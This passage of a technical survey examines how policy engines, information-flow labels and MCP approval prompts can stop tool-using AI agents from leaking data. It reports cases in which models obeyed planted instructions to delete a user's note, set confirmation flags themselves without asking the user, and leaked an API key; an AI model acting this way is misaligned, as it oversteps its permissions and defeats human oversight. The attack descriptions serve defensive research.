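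All four models resisted every one of the benchmark's attacks even without a policy. (The 39.9% that Progent started from was for the much older GPT-4o, so it may overstate what Progent would add to a current model.) The researchers therefore simulated the worst case, in which any agent that reads an injected instruction obeys it:

| | Attacks resisted, of 735 | Tasks completed, of 735 |
|---|---|---|
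| Without a policy | 425–621 | 494–558 |
| With a policy | 735 | 294–351 |

The ranges cover the four models. The policy blocked everything it forbids, but also a good deal of legitimate work. To get the guarantee, developers would also have to write the whole application in the typed language, including the code around the agent.

### A tool that nobody has described

Suppose the company connects a sixth tool, `upload_file`, which sends a file to a sharing site, and nobody updates the policy.

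| Language | What somebody has to add | What happens until then |
|---|---|---|
| Progent's rules | rules for its arguments | the engine refuses it, unless the model that writes the task's policy allows it |
| AgentGuard's attributes | labels, or a rule for each pair of tools | the engine allows it |
| Cedar on AgentCore | a `permit` rule, or a `forbid` rule if a general `permit` already covers every tool | the engine refuses it, or allows it under the general `permit` |
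| Logic program | facts about its effects | the engine allows it |
| Types | a function with a signature | any program that uses it fails the check |

AgentGuard's entry follows from its documentation, where an agent can retrieve and mail a document when the only loaded rule is a prohibition that doesn't apply. For Cedar, the general permit is realistic. The example in HKU SPACE AI Hub's *Secure AI agents with Policy and Lambda interceptors in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026) begins with a rule that lets every authenticated user invoke any tool, then forbids some users from invoking one of the tools.

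The logic program allows the tool because answer set programming treats anything it can't derive as false. Without a fact that `upload_file` sends data outside, the rule for asking a person never applies. The simplified vetting rules that Ravindran and Deochake publish also admit any tool unless the solver can derive a reason to deny it. A company could fix this by adding one rule that blocks any tool without a recorded set of effects.

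### Rules from several authors

In a company, several people write rules, and some of the rules will conflict. Cedar resolves these conflicts in favor of refusal. According to AWS, the engine allows a call only if at least one `permit` rule matches it and no `forbid` rule does.

Say the IT department permits every tool, the data protection officer forbids email to outside addresses, and the sales team permits email to the accountant, Kim, at `kim@accountants.example`. The agent tries to email March's total to Kim. Both permits match, but so does the officer's prohibition, so Cedar refuses. The sales team's rule can't override the prohibition by being more specific or more recent. The email can go out only if the officer adds an exception for Kim's address to the prohibition, and that exception would also let the agent send Kim the customer table.

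This makes the order of the rules irrelevant and prevents anyone from weakening a colleague's prohibition by adding a permission. For emergencies, AWS's *Common policy patterns* recommends a single `forbid` rule without conditions, which stops every tool at once. But any rule author can also block everyone else's legitimate work.

Other systems would decide the same case differently. The engine in agent-policy's *Policy Language Reference* sorts policies by a priority number and applies the first match. If the IT department's general permission came first, the email to Kim would go out, but so would an email sending the customer table to a stranger. ai-tool-guard's *Policy* ranks refusal first, then a request for approval, then permission. This suits the managers' policy well, because the officer could require approval for outside email and the engine would ask a person even if the other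 two rules permitted it. But ai-tool-guard allows any call that matches no rule, including calls to a tool the rule writers forgot.

Progent stacks policies in layers. The engine checks the highest layer first and moves to the next only if no rule matches. A company can therefore put fixed rules above the ones that the model writes for each task. Shi, He and colleagues claim that the combined policy never allows a call that the upper layer doesn't allow. Under their own procedure, this is true only of calls that the upper layer explicitly forbids. If the upper layer has no rule for `upload_file`, the lower one can allow it. A permission in the upper layer also overrides a prohibition in the lower one, so upper-layer permissions should be narrow.

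### Policies written by a language model

The case for having a model write policies is that the right permissions depend on the task. An agent needs `send_email` to mail the accountant but not to summarise support tickets, and no administrator can write a separate policy for every request. Progent's results suggest that models do this fairly well. Fewer than 5% of AgentDojo's attacks succeeded, whichever model wrote the policies.

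Models can also turn a general rule into rules for specific tools. AWS lets administrators describe a policy in ordinary language and has a model draft the Cedar rules. In Classmethod's *Policy feature (preview) has been added to Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2025), the writer asked for orders to be viewable but not changeable. The service used information about the connected tools to draft one rule permitting those that read orders and another prohibiting those that create or update them. The writer found this convenient for a first draft but didn't know how much it could handle. *GuardAgent*, by Xiang and colleagues, uses a model to convert safety requests into code that checks another agent's actions. Its accuracy was over 98% on a benchmark of access to health records, but just over 83% on one for web agents.

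When a model drafts rules from manifests, any errors in the manifests carry over into the rules. Most of Progent's remaining failures on ASB occurred because the attacker's tools closely resembled legitimate ones in name and description and seemed relevant to the task. The researchers doubt that a person could have told them apart without knowing which tools to trust. When people who did know wrote the rules by hand, no attack succeeded.

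The other worry is that an attacker could manipulate Progent's updating model by putting instructions in the tool results it reads. To reduce this risk, a model decides before seeing a result whether an update is needed. The researchers tried three attacks aimed at the updates, including a plain request to permit the attacker's tools, and automatically approved every expansion. The attack success rate rose only slightly. This is good evidence that the design resists those three attacks, but a determined attacker would try others, and the solver's check helps only if whoever approves the expansions can recognise a bad one.

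A model-written policy is at least easier to control than a model that judges each call, because people can read the policy before it takes effect and the engine then applies it the same way every time. In ToolGuardian's tests, the model that judged calls directly also needed about 2,700 input tokens (pieces of text) for every decision.

The main difficulty with using a task policy to enforce the company's policy is that a task policy covers what the agent needs to do what the user asked, and Progent assumes that the user's request is harmless. If an employee asks the assistant to send the customer list to a supplier, a model that does its job well will write a rule allowing exactly that email. The managers' rule would have to be in the fixed layer above, where a person has already worked out what "customer records" and "leave the company" mean for each tool.

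## How can a policy govern what several tools do together?

A policy engine that judges each call separately can allow two calls that together break the policy. In an example from Adam and colleagues that involves no attacker, a user asks an agent to set up a new project by copying a configuration file from an older one, and later asks it to publish the new project on GitHub. The configuration file contains an API key, a password that lets one program use another's service. Copying a file between two of the user's folders is harmless, and the user asked the agent to publish the project, but together the two calls put the key on the internet. The researchers observed this with Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic.

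A rule about either tool alone would have to forbid copying configuration files or publishing projects. Adam and colleagues expect users to switch off restrictions that broad. A narrower rule has to connect the second call to the first, so the engine needs the history *h* and a way to determine which earlier results went into the current call.

### The lethal trifecta

The programmer Simon Willison gave the best-known account of dangerous combinations. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, names three capabilities that together let an attacker steal data:

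- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any text or image that an attacker could control
- a way to send information out.

An agent with all three can read a planted instruction, fetch the private data and send it to the attacker. The invented company's assistant needs only two tools for this. `run_query` returns both private data and untrusted content, because anyone can file a support ticket, and `send_email` can send the data out. It is also hard to list every way that data can leave. Willison points out that a tool can pass information to an attacker by loading an image from the web or offering the user a link to click.

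The danger comes from the set of tools in a session, so no label on a single tool can express it. The Model Context Protocol blog gives the example of a `search_emails` tool. If the session has no way to send data out, the worst the tool can do is mislead the user. Once someone connects a second server that can post to the web, the two together can be used to steal data, and neither server's author can prevent this. Willison notes that vendors usually fix such attacks in their own products by blocking the way data gets out, but they can't do so for combinations that users assemble themselves. He advises those users to avoid combining access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to send data out.

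A host could instead track each session as it runs. The MCP blog quotes a suggestion that tools declare whether they read private data, return untrusted content or can send data out. Once a session became tainted, the host would block outgoing calls or ask a person to approve them. This needs very little record-keeping, but it is crude. At the invented company, the first query for support tickets brings in both private data and untrusted content, so every later message to an outsider would need approval.

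The trifecta also covers only theft by an attacker. The API key leaked without any untrusted content, and an employee could carelessly ask the assistant to mail the customer list to a supplier. The managers' policy forbids that too, so the assistant can violate it with only private data and a way to send it out.

### Labels that travel with the data

Information-flow control attaches labels to data instead of to the session. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, describe two kinds of label for agents. A confidentiality label gives the set of people who may read a piece of data. An integrity label marks it as trusted or untrusted. If a program makes *z* out of *x* and *y*, then *z* gets the combined label,

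ℓ<sub>z</sub> = ℓ<sub>x</sub> ⊔ ℓ<sub>y</sub>.

For confidentiality, ⊔ keeps only the people on both lists. If A, B and C may read *x*, and B, C and D may read *y*, only B and C may read the result, *z*. For integrity, *z* is untrusted if either input is. An outgoing call passes the confidentiality check if every recipient may read the data.

In the earlier example, the assistant posts "4471 Harbour Road" to a chat channel shared with a supplier. If the address is a customer's, the labels work like this:

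| Step | Who may read the data |
|---|---|
| An employee asks the assistant to tell the supplier where to deliver | anyone |
| `run_query` returns "4471 Harbour Road" from the customer table | staff |
| The model writes "Deliver to 4471 Harbour Road" from the request and the result | staff |
| The model calls `post_message` for a channel that includes the supplier | the supplier isn't staff, so the engine asks a person |

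If the address comes from the company's list of offices, which anyone may read, the message keeps the label "anyone" and the engine allows an identical call.

Somebody has to decide the labels of the original data, such as "staff" for the customer table, and when a label may be removed. March's sales total comes from customers' orders, so under the combining rule it is for staff only and can't go to the accountant. Deliberately removing a confidentiality label is called declassification, and the company would need a rule that declassifies monthly totals to let the accountant see them.

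### Why one model spreads labels to everything

An engine can follow each value through an ordinary program from one line to the next. A language model, however, takes the whole conversation as input, and nobody can reliably tell which parts of it influenced a given word of output. The safe default is therefore to give all of the model's output the combined label of everything in its context.

After the query in the example, the model's context therefore carries the label "staff", and so does everything the model writes afterwards. If the model then tells the supplier that the delivery is running ten minutes late, the engine has to stop that message too. The labels effectively work like the cruder rule from the previous section, which requires approval for every outside message after any query for customer records.

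Integrity labels spread the same way. Once the model has read a support ticket, all its later calls come from an untrusted context. A policy that forbids consequential actions from such a context would stop the assistant from moving a meeting or sending a routine email for the rest of the session.

### CaMeL and FIDES

Two designs from 2025, CaMeL and FIDES, limit this spread by dividing the work between two models, as Willison proposed in 2023. A planning model chooses tool calls without reading untrusted data, while a quarantined model reads the data but has no tools.

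In CaMeL, by Debenedetti and colleagues, the planning model writes a complete program before any tool runs. For a request to summarise the week's tickets for the head of support, the program might be:

```
tickets = run_query("SELECT text FROM tickets WHERE week = 40")
summary = quarantined_model("Summarise these tickets", tickets)
send_email("support.head@company.example", summary)
```

An interpreter then runs the program and makes the calls, according to *CaMeLoT* (2026), a proposal to extend the system. A planted ticket can change the contents of `tickets` and `summary`, but the program has already fixed the tools, their order and the recipient.

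That isn't enough if the employee asks for a reply to whoever filed the latest ticket, because the recipient then comes from the data. So the interpreter also labels every value with its sources and the people who may read it. Before each call, a policy written as a Python function receives the tool's name, the arguments and these labels, and returns "allow" or "deny". A policy for `send_email` could deny the call if the recipient isn't allowed to read the body.

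FIDES comes from Microsoft. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, let the model choose its calls one at a time, as an ordinary agent does. The same task would go as follows:

1. The planning model calls `run_query`. The result would change the label of the model's context, so FIDES stores it in a variable and gives the model only the variable's name.
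2. The planning model asks the quarantined model to summarise the variable. The summary goes into a second variable, which is untrusted as well.
3. The planning model calls `send_email` with the second variable as the body, and FIDES fills in the text.
4. The policy engine checks the labels. The decision to send came from a trusted context and the head of support may read the tickets, so the email goes out.

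The planning model's context still contains no untrusted text when it makes its next call. The planted instruction can at worst distort the summary. If the planning model needs only a small fact, such as whether any ticket mentions a refund, it can have the quarantined model answer in a fixed format. A yes-or-no answer can't contain an instruction, although an attacker may still be able to control which answer comes back.

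Some tasks require the planning model to read data before it can choose the right calls. Costa and colleagues call a task data-independent if a single sequence of calls and a single final response solve it regardless of the stored data. Mailing a summary is data-independent if the calls can pass variables along, but "complete the tasks due today in my to-do app" isn't, because the right calls depend on the list. CaMeL's plan can't depend on results that arrive while it runs. FIDES lets the planning model read a variable, but the context then takes on the variable's label, and the policy restricts what the model can do afterward.

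### What the two designs cost

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, the benchmark of prompt-injection attacks also used for Progent. FIDES stopped every attack when it had suitable policies, but attacks got through when the policy checks were off, so hiding data in variables isn't enough by itself. With the checks on, FIDES completed 8% more tasks on average than a basic planner when both used GPT-4o, and 16% more with OpenAI's reasoning model o1. With the checks off, it completed 6.3% fewer tasks than the basic planner, so the extra machinery itself reduces task completion.

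Later accounts differ on how much CaMeL reduces task performance. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that it eliminates nearly all of AgentDojo's attacks with comparable task performance. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which applies CaMeL to systems of several agents, describes the loss as comparatively modest and says it should shrink as models get better at planning and writing code. Kolluri and colleagues, several of whom also worked on FIDES, cite the papers on CaMeL and FIDES and put the loss from such defences at up to 30% of task completion on AgentDojo.

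They also argue that this comparison is unfair to the defences. It counts a task as failed if the engine blocks a necessary call, but lets the undefended agent make any call it likes, as though a person had approved each one. Real products do ask people. GitHub Copilot Chat, for example, makes read-only calls by itself and asks the user about others. Kolluri and colleagues therefore count how often an agent would have to ask. Write *v*(*τ*) for the number of calls in run *τ* that the policy doesn't allow. Their first measure adds up *v*(*τ*) over all successful runs. The second is the share of the *n* tasks that the agent completes with at most *k* approvals each:

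TCR@*k* = (1/*n*) × (number of tasks completed with *v*(*τ*) ≤ *k*).

Even simple information-flow control reduced the number of approvals on AgentDojo by a factor of up to 1.5 without losing any tasks. PRUDENTIA, the paper's own agent, extends FIDES by telling the model the labels and policies, so it can plan around them, and by letting it ask a person to vouch for a piece of data. If a harmless email lists ten things to do, each needing a consequential call, a person can read the email once and mark it as trusted instead of approving ten calls. PRUDENTIA needed up to 1.9 times fewer approvals than FIDES and completed up to 9% more tasks without any approvals. These counts come from runs without attacks and assume that a person would approve every blocked call in a successful run. Vouching for data also puts more risk on a single decision, because someone who overlooks an eleventh, planted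 item in the email has authorised that as well.

The usual FIDES policy for tools that send data out is too permissive for this company. It allows a call if either the recipients may read the data or the decision to send came from a trusted context. Because FIDES treats users as trusted, the second condition lets an employee have the customer table mailed to a supplier just by asking. The managers' policy needs the first condition every time, which would block more calls than the published figures reflect. Both designs also rely on the tools being trustworthy, so a mail server that secretly copies in another recipient would defeat them.

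### FORGE

FORGE puts the tracking outside the agent, so a company can add it to an agent it already has. Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, build a graph of everything that happens in a session and write policies as rules over the graph. The system works in five steps:

1. Wrappers around the agent's calls to models and tools record each message, tool call and result as an event.
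2. FORGE draws an edge from each event to any later event that may depend on it. A message from a model depends on every message in the history that the model received.
3. When the agent attempts a tool call or web request, FORGE holds it until the graph includes everything the action depends on.
4. A policy engine combines the graph with facts about the action and the user's verified identity, and works out everything that follows from the rules.
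5. If the rules yield a denial, FORGE blocks the action and returns an explanation to the agent. If they yield only a permission, the action goes ahead. If they yield neither, a default applies.

The rules are in Datalog, a logic language developed for querying databases, and look much like the logic program in the previous section. Datalog is deliberately limited, so that an engine always finishes and always reaches the same answer from the same facts. In a form adapted from the FORGE paper, the company's policy would be:

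```
HasRecords(e) :- CustomerRecords(e).
HasRecords(e) :- DependsOn(e, d), HasRecords(d).

Deny(a) :- SendsOutside(a), HasRecords(a), not Approved(a).
```

The first line marks events that contain customer records, such as the result of a query. The second marks every event that depends on a marked one. Because `HasRecords` appears on both sides of the second line, the marking follows chains of any length, for example from a query result to a file, then to a second agent, then to an email. The last line denies any unapproved outgoing action that depends on the records.

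This one rule covers email, chat, gists and shell commands. Somebody still has to supply the facts about which calls send data outside (the map *Ê* again), but adding a sixth tool requires only new facts. As with the earlier logic program, the rule won't stop calls to a tool that nobody has described unless the company denies calls by default and writes rules for what it permits.

The API key example from the start of this section shows why it helps to track dependencies between calls as well as the calls themselves. In a case study with Copilot Chat, FORGE blocked the agent from publishing code until a scanner for keys and passwords had passed every recent edit. A scan counted only if it depended on the edit, so the agent couldn't scan first and add the key later. A key could still get through if the scanner failed to recognise it.

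Step 2 brings back the problem of spreading labels, because everything a model writes depends on everything it has read. The graph helps most when several agents work at once. If one agent reads customer records and another then messages a supplier, a list of calls shows only their order, while the graph shows that the message didn't depend on the records.

Within a single agent, Palumbo and colleagues avoid the problem by checking the arguments of tool calls. Under their "provenance" policy, an agent that has read untrusted text may still send something out if the user asked for that kind of action and the destination appears in the user's request or in records the operator maintains. A planted ticket therefore can't add an address. The company would still need its own rule, however, because the policy is meant to stop attackers and would let an employee send the customer table to any address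 in the request.

### How FORGE performed

The main test used AgentDojo with GPT-4o, over five rounds of 97 ordinary tasks and 949 runs with attacks. In the results below, the agent also received a reminder of the user's request after each batch of tool results, which by itself reduces successful attacks:

| Protection | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack | Attacks that succeeded | Mean time per run |
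|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reminder only | 83.7% | 72.5% | 14.1% | 5.9 s |
| A model chooses which tools are available | 73.4% | 69.5% | 3.1% | 6.4 s |
| FORGE with FIDES's policy | 33.2% | 34.4% | 0.6% | 10.2 s |
| FORGE with the provenance policy | 62.5% | 63.8% | 0.9% | 7.7 s |

In the third row, labels prevented the agent from completing more than half of the tasks it could otherwise complete. This is a good measure of the effect of labels when one model reads everything, but it is weak evidence about FIDES as a whole, because the test used FIDES's policy with the benchmark's ordinary agent, which doesn't hide data in variables.

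The provenance policy recovers much of that loss but still completes about a quarter fewer ordinary tasks than the reminder alone. Choosing the tools in advance completed more tasks than either FORGE policy, but roughly two more attacks in every hundred succeeded. A company might reasonably prefer choosing tools in advance if the worst an attack could do is add an unwanted calendar entry, but probably not if an attack could steal a customer table.

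The remaining successes are less worrying than they look, because AgentDojo counts some attacks as successful when the agent merely attempts the attacker's calls. After discounting runs in which FORGE blocked all those calls, the provenance policy's attack success rate falls to 0.2%. In the successes that remain, the agent recommended an attacker's hotel in its reply to the user, which involves no tool call for FORGE to block. The agent's reply can also leak customer records if the user is an outsider.

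Palumbo and colleagues ran three smaller tests as well:

- With GPT-4.1-mini, an instruction not to leak secrets failed in all five trials, and FORGE prevented the leak in all five trials of each of three setups. The agent completed its ordinary task every time.
- In a system of several agents that look up drug labels, FORGE stopped all unauthorised lookups, of which there had been 40 in 15 trials without it. The answers remained correct.
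- On customer-service tasks, average success rose from 74.7% to 81.5% for an airline and from 86.3% to 87.4% for a shop. A blocked agent receives an explanation and can correct its mistake, so enforcement doesn't always cost tasks.

FORGE's guarantee holds only if its wrappers catch every relevant action and record accurate facts. It also covers only the rules as written. When a model translated the airline's policy into Datalog five times, success on 15 test runs ranged from 67% to 100%. The worst translation blocked legitimate cancellations because it turned one ground for cancelling into a requirement for every cancellation.

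### Making labels mandatory in MCP

All these systems need labels on tools and data, but MCP servers don't have to supply any. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) proposes requiring every MCP server to declare at least what a tool can do (such as read, write or execute), whether its data are confidential, and whether its output is verified. A label could also be "unsure", in which case an engine could ask a person.

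Their example is an assistant that resolves calendar clashes. A user enters an appointment at a clinic for sexually transmitted diseases, and it overlaps with a work meeting. The assistant moves the meeting and emails the colleague, giving the clinic appointment as the reason. Again there is no attacker, and the assistant is supposed to make each of these tool calls.

Doshi and colleagues start from the harm and work back to rules, using a method of hazard analysis from aviation. For each person affected, the developers list what that person could lose and which behaviour of the system would cause it. They then turn the results into rules of four kinds:

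- A blocklist forbids a flow, such as private details going into an email.
- A "mustlist" requires one, such as a notice to every attendee after a meeting moves.
- An allowlist lets a flow proceed without a question, such as the first notice to each attendee.
- A confirmation rule asks the user, for instance about including a private detail.

The policy function used so far can allow, refuse, change or hold a call, but it can't make the agent produce one, so it has no counterpart to the mustlist. An engine can approximate a mustlist by refusing other calls until the agent makes the required one. FORGE does something like this in the Copilot case study, where it blocks further edits once more than 1,000 changed lines are waiting for a security scan. But if the agent stops after moving the meeting, the engine has no further call to refuse, and the attendees never hear about the change.

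The evidence for the proposal is still thin. Doshi and colleagues built a formal model of the calendar assistant in Alloy, a language for checking designs, and had its analyser search every sequence of steps up to a fixed length. It soon found leaks without the rules but none with them, and the rules still allowed harmless sequences. This shows that the rules are consistent and work as intended in the model, but no running system has used them. The labels could also be false, so the proposal relies on trusted vendors or on certification for tools from outside.

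### Limits on combined effects

Labels follow data, but some policies limit the combined effect of several calls. Trofimov and Novikov describe an agent that has €1,500 to book a trip. To save time, it books a €900 flight and a €700 hotel in parallel. Each is within budget and both bookings succeed, but the total is €1,600. The agent then gives up and cancels the hotel, but the flight is non-refundable.

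A policy engine that keeps a running total can still miss this. If it checks both calls before either booking has finished, it finds nothing spent so far and allows both. It has to set money aside at the moment it allows a call. With *s* for money spent and *r* for money set aside, a new call costing *a* may go ahead only if

*s* + *r* + *a* ≤ 1,500.

If the flight comes first, the engine sets aside €900 and then refuses the €700 hotel, because the total would be €1,600. Spending stays within the budget, but the traveller has a flight and nowhere to stay. To avoid that, the agent would have to learn both prices before paying for either, so the airline and the hotel need to offer a quote or a temporary hold. The engine also needs the result of each call. If the airline's reply never arrives, the engine can't determine whether the €900 has been spent or is available again.

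### Eight anomalies in three families

Trofimov and Novikov list eight such problems. Their catalogue covers whether a task's effects are consistent and leaves out policy violations as such, but a spending limit depends on the same facts.

| Family | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertain outcome | an effect happens twice | the agent pays an invoice again after a lost reply |
| | a required effect is missing | the agent completes an order although the payment failed |
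| | the agent undoes something that may not have happened | a refund for a payment that never went through |
| Structure of the task | an effect outlives an abandoned task | the non-refundable flight |
| | an effect comes too early | a job offer goes out before approval, which is then denied |
| | an effect relies on one that gets cancelled | invitations name a room that another branch of the task has released |
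| Contact with others | two tasks make conflicting changes | two agents publish incompatible updates to one file |
| | an outsider reacts to an effect that is later undone | a supplier acts on an offer that the company withdraws |

The first family contains the three mistakes an agent can make when it doesn't know whether a call worked: repeating it, continuing as if it had succeeded, and undoing it. Waiting avoids all three but leaves the task unfinished. No policy engine can determine by itself whether a payment went through, because only the payment service has that information. The service would have to recognise repeated requests or let the agent look up the payment's status.

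The engine can't handle several other anomalies on its own. If a task requires two irreversible purchases from different companies, a crash after the first leaves the task half done. To prevent this, both companies would have to support a procedure in which each prepares its purchase and neither purchase goes through until both are ready. If conflicting changes can't be reversed, something must put them in order beforehand, such as a program that controls all access to the shared file.

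Trofimov and Novikov derive these limits from their definitions and leave formal proofs for later. They also compare six existing systems for running agents and find that none covers all eight anomalies. The supplier's reaction is the hardest to handle, because the supplier may have no agreement with the company on withdrawn offers. The company can cancel its offer but not the materials the supplier has already bought, so it can protect itself only by holding the offer back until it is sure.

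## Where should the policy be enforced?

Once a company has a rule and a map from calls to effects, a program has to apply them before a call takes effect. It can do this at several points between the model and the service that carries out the call. The operating system and the network can also block parts of a call.

| Enforcement point | What a check there can use | What it lacks | Who controls it |
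|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions to the model | the whole conversation | the power to block a call | whoever writes the prompt |
| Host | the user's request and every tool call and result | what a server does with a call | the host's maker, and the company through its settings |
| Gateway | calls and results from every host routed through it | the user's request, and any call that takes another route | the company |
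| Tool server | the arguments and its own code | calls to other servers, and whether the host has asked the user | the server's author |
| The service's own access control | the account, and the actual rows or recipients | why the agent made the call, and where data go afterwards | the service's operator, and the company through account permissions |
| Operating system or network | files opened, programs started, connections made | the meaning of the data, and anything on a remote machine | the company, on its own machines |

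The fake Postmark package shows why it matters where a policy is enforced. Its server added the blind copy after the host and any gateway had handled the call. The mail service needed the extra address to deliver the copy, so a rule there about outside recipients could have stopped it. But a rule at the mail service can't check whether a street address in the message came from the customer table. That check requires both the query result and the email, which are available together only at the host or at a gateway that carries both calls.

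Instructions to the model are still worth writing, because a forbidden call that the model never attempts doesn't have to be refused. Containers and firewalls can cut off a program's network access regardless of what the model writes, but as with AgentBox, they can't determine whether the data sent over a permitted connection follows the policy.

### Asking the user through the host

The managers' rule needs a person to approve some calls, and in MCP two programs can ask. The host can show a dialog before it forwards a call. The server can also ask, through a feature called elicitation, but it depends on the host to relay the question. As Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* (2026) describes the exchange, a tool that deletes a database table could use it like this:

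1. The host sends the call. The request also lists what the host supports, including whether it can relay questions.
2. The server deletes nothing yet. It returns a result of the type `input_required`, with a message for the user and a description of the form to fill in.
3. The host shows the question and makes clear which server is asking.
4. The host sends the original call again with the user's answer, which is accept, decline, or cancel if the user closed the dialog without choosing.
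5. The server deletes the table only if the user accepted.

To collect passwords or payment details, the server has to send the user to a web page instead, so the host never receives them. "Accept" then means only that the user agreed to open the page.

Before July 2026, a server could send its question to the host in a request of its own, over a connection that both sides kept open. Model Context Protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests* (2026) replaces that method with the repeated call, which should make elicitation easier to offer. On the Model Context Protocol blog, the head of product at the database company Supabase says its server couldn't easily support elicitation before because it keeps no state between calls. With the new method, its tools can request confirmation before running a query that would delete data.

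Some hosts can't relay a server's questions to the user. MCP requires servers to handle this case but doesn't specify how. A server can fail open, which means going ahead without an answer, or fail closed, which means refusing. *When Neither Side Confirms* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a server for the computing platform Kubernetes whose confirmation rules fail open by default. Another server, for the mapping program QGIS, skips its own confirmation by default because its developers expect the host to ask. If the host's developers expect the server to ask, the user is never asked. Servers that refuse can now return a standard error, since Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists a code for a missing client capability.

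### How often nobody asks

Yao and colleagues measured both sides by reading source code. They took 1,000 repositories from the official MCP registry, the 200 with the most GitHub stars and 800 chosen at random. They counted a tool as destructive if some call to it can irreversibly delete or overwrite data, send messages, move money or run arbitrary commands. This definition is broader than MCP's own and would include `send_email`, `post_message` and `run_shell`.

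| What the server does by default | Estimated share of destructive tools |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 70% |
| Sets a destructive annotation but never asks | 20% |
| Requires a confirmation that the model can supply | 8.9% |
| Asks the user, but goes ahead if the host can't relay the question | 0.2% |
| Refuses unless a person has answered | 0.5% |

An estimated 90% of destructive tools (95% interval: 82% to 95%) therefore have no server-side confirmation. The split between "nothing" and "annotation only" is much less certain, with an interval of 43% to 88% for "nothing".

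To get these figures, the researchers had an ordinary program find the tools and flag those whose names, descriptions, annotations or code suggested they were destructive. Two language models from different companies then read the code of 366 flagged tools, and a third settled their disagreements, which left 269 tools classed as destructive. Two people independently labelled 60 of the tools and chose the same kind of confirmation for 58 of them. They were stricter than the models about what counts as destructive, and considered some of the actions reversible or harmless.

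The flagging program missed 83% of the destructive tools in the 40 repositories that the researchers reviewed in full. They added the missed tools to the estimate, so the 90% figure relies heavily on those 40 repositories. The figure is still fairly stable, since leaving out any one repository keeps it between 87% and 91%.

Only 19 of the 1,000 repositories had tools that used elicitation by default, asking the user before a destructive action. There were 168 such tools. When the host couldn't relay the question, 38 refused to act, 30 went ahead, and 100 accepted a confirmation from the model instead.

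Such a confirmation is typically an extra argument, like `confirm=true`, which does not show whether a person has agreed. The researchers tested this with a small server that stores notes. In one set of 160 runs, a user asked for a note to be deleted. The model supplied the flag on its first call in 135 of them, before the server had requested it and without consulting the user.

In the list of notes, they also planted an instruction to delete another note called "tax records 2025". Four of five low-cost models together deleted it in 479 of 960 runs, ranging from 10 of 240 for one model to 215 of 240 for another. The fifth model never tried. When the planted text didn't mention the flag, the models still set it and deleted the note in 127 of 169 attempts. A stronger model might attempt fewer deletions, but the flag would do little to stop the ones it did attempt.

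### What hosts do by default

Hosts filled few of these gaps. Yao and colleagues examined 41 popular open-source hosts, made up of 25 applications and 16 software kits (SDKs) for building agents. By default, 32 of them, including all 16 kits, had no approval step for an ordinary MCP call. Seven had one, including Visual Studio Code and Google's Gemini CLI. Of the other two, OpenAI's Codex CLI relied on the tool's annotations, and Qwen Code used a language model to judge the call. AI agents traced the code for this part of the study, and an agent from another vendor got the same result for all 20 hosts it rechecked.

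Kit makers leave approval to application developers, and 12 of the 16 kits offer either an approval option or a place to insert a check. Some hosts also behave differently when nobody is there to answer an approval request. Codex CLI refused every test call then, while the coding agent Crush approves calls automatically.

The researchers then paired each of the 269 destructive tools with each of the 25 applications. In 60.7% of pairs, weighted to represent the registry, the call would run without enforced approval. The host would prompt for approval in 31.9% of pairs and the server in 2.9%.

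The 60.7% figure is close to the share of applications with no approval step (16 of 25, or 64%), so it depends mostly on which applications the researchers chose. When they added seven closed-source products, including Claude Code and Cursor, the figure fell to 47.5%, about what one would expect if all seven ask for approval. When they added the 16 kits instead, it rose to 74.9%. The study also counts each pair equally regardless of how many people use it, so it describes how software is set up rather than how many deletions happen without approval.

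In *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications*, Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi (2026) covered many more applications in less detail. They collected 1,723 from GitHub and had a language model read up to 20 relevant files from each. Of the 1,714 with a clear answer, 638 (37.2%) had a step that blocks a tool call until the user approves it. That share is not far from the 32% (eight of 25 applications) that Yao and colleagues found either asking before ordinary calls or deciding from annotations.

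The two shares measure different things, however. Majeed and colleagues looked for an approval step anywhere in the code they read, while Yao and colleagues checked whether one was active in a fresh installation. Majeed and colleagues give the desktop application 5ire as an example of an application that asks for approval, but Yao and colleagues list it as having no approval step by default, though the two studies may have read different versions. The 37.2% is therefore probably too high as an estimate of how many applications ask for approval without being configured to. On the other hand, the model could have missed approval code outside its 20 files, and nearly a third of the sample consisted of developer tools and infrastructure, where an approval dialog may make little sense.

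Other controls were more common. Majeed and colleagues found that 77.2% of applications let users choose in advance which servers or tools are active, and 90.8% kept logs. One in five had neither an approval step nor a list of permitted tools. A list of tools is too coarse for the company's policy, and a log would only help the company find a leak after it happened.

### What more prompts would cost

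Yao and colleagues also calculated what would happen if everyone changed a default. These are their results for the 25 applications:

| Change | Destructive pairs that run unapproved | Destructive pairs that the server refuses | Harmless flagged pairs where someone asks the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.7% | 0.7% | 32.5% |
| Every host relays elicitation | 56.7% | 0% | 35.2% |
| Every host asks unless a tool is declared read-only or non-destructive | 5.4% | 0.7% | 82.6% |
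| Every destructive tool fails closed | 0% | 71.0% | 32.5% |

Better support for elicitation would hardly help, because so few servers use it. Failing closed is safe but would make most destructive tools useless on today's hosts. Servers would also refuse some calls that the user had already approved in the host's own dialog, because the server has no access to that approval. The researchers propose letting a host declare that it obtains human approval, so that a server would refuse only when nobody had asked the user.

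The host's default makes the biggest difference. The remaining 5.4% consists of destructive tools that their authors declared safe, so it depends on how honest and careful those authors are. This figure is somewhat low because it covers only tools that the program had flagged. With the missed tools included, the figure for all 41 hosts is at least 10.6%.

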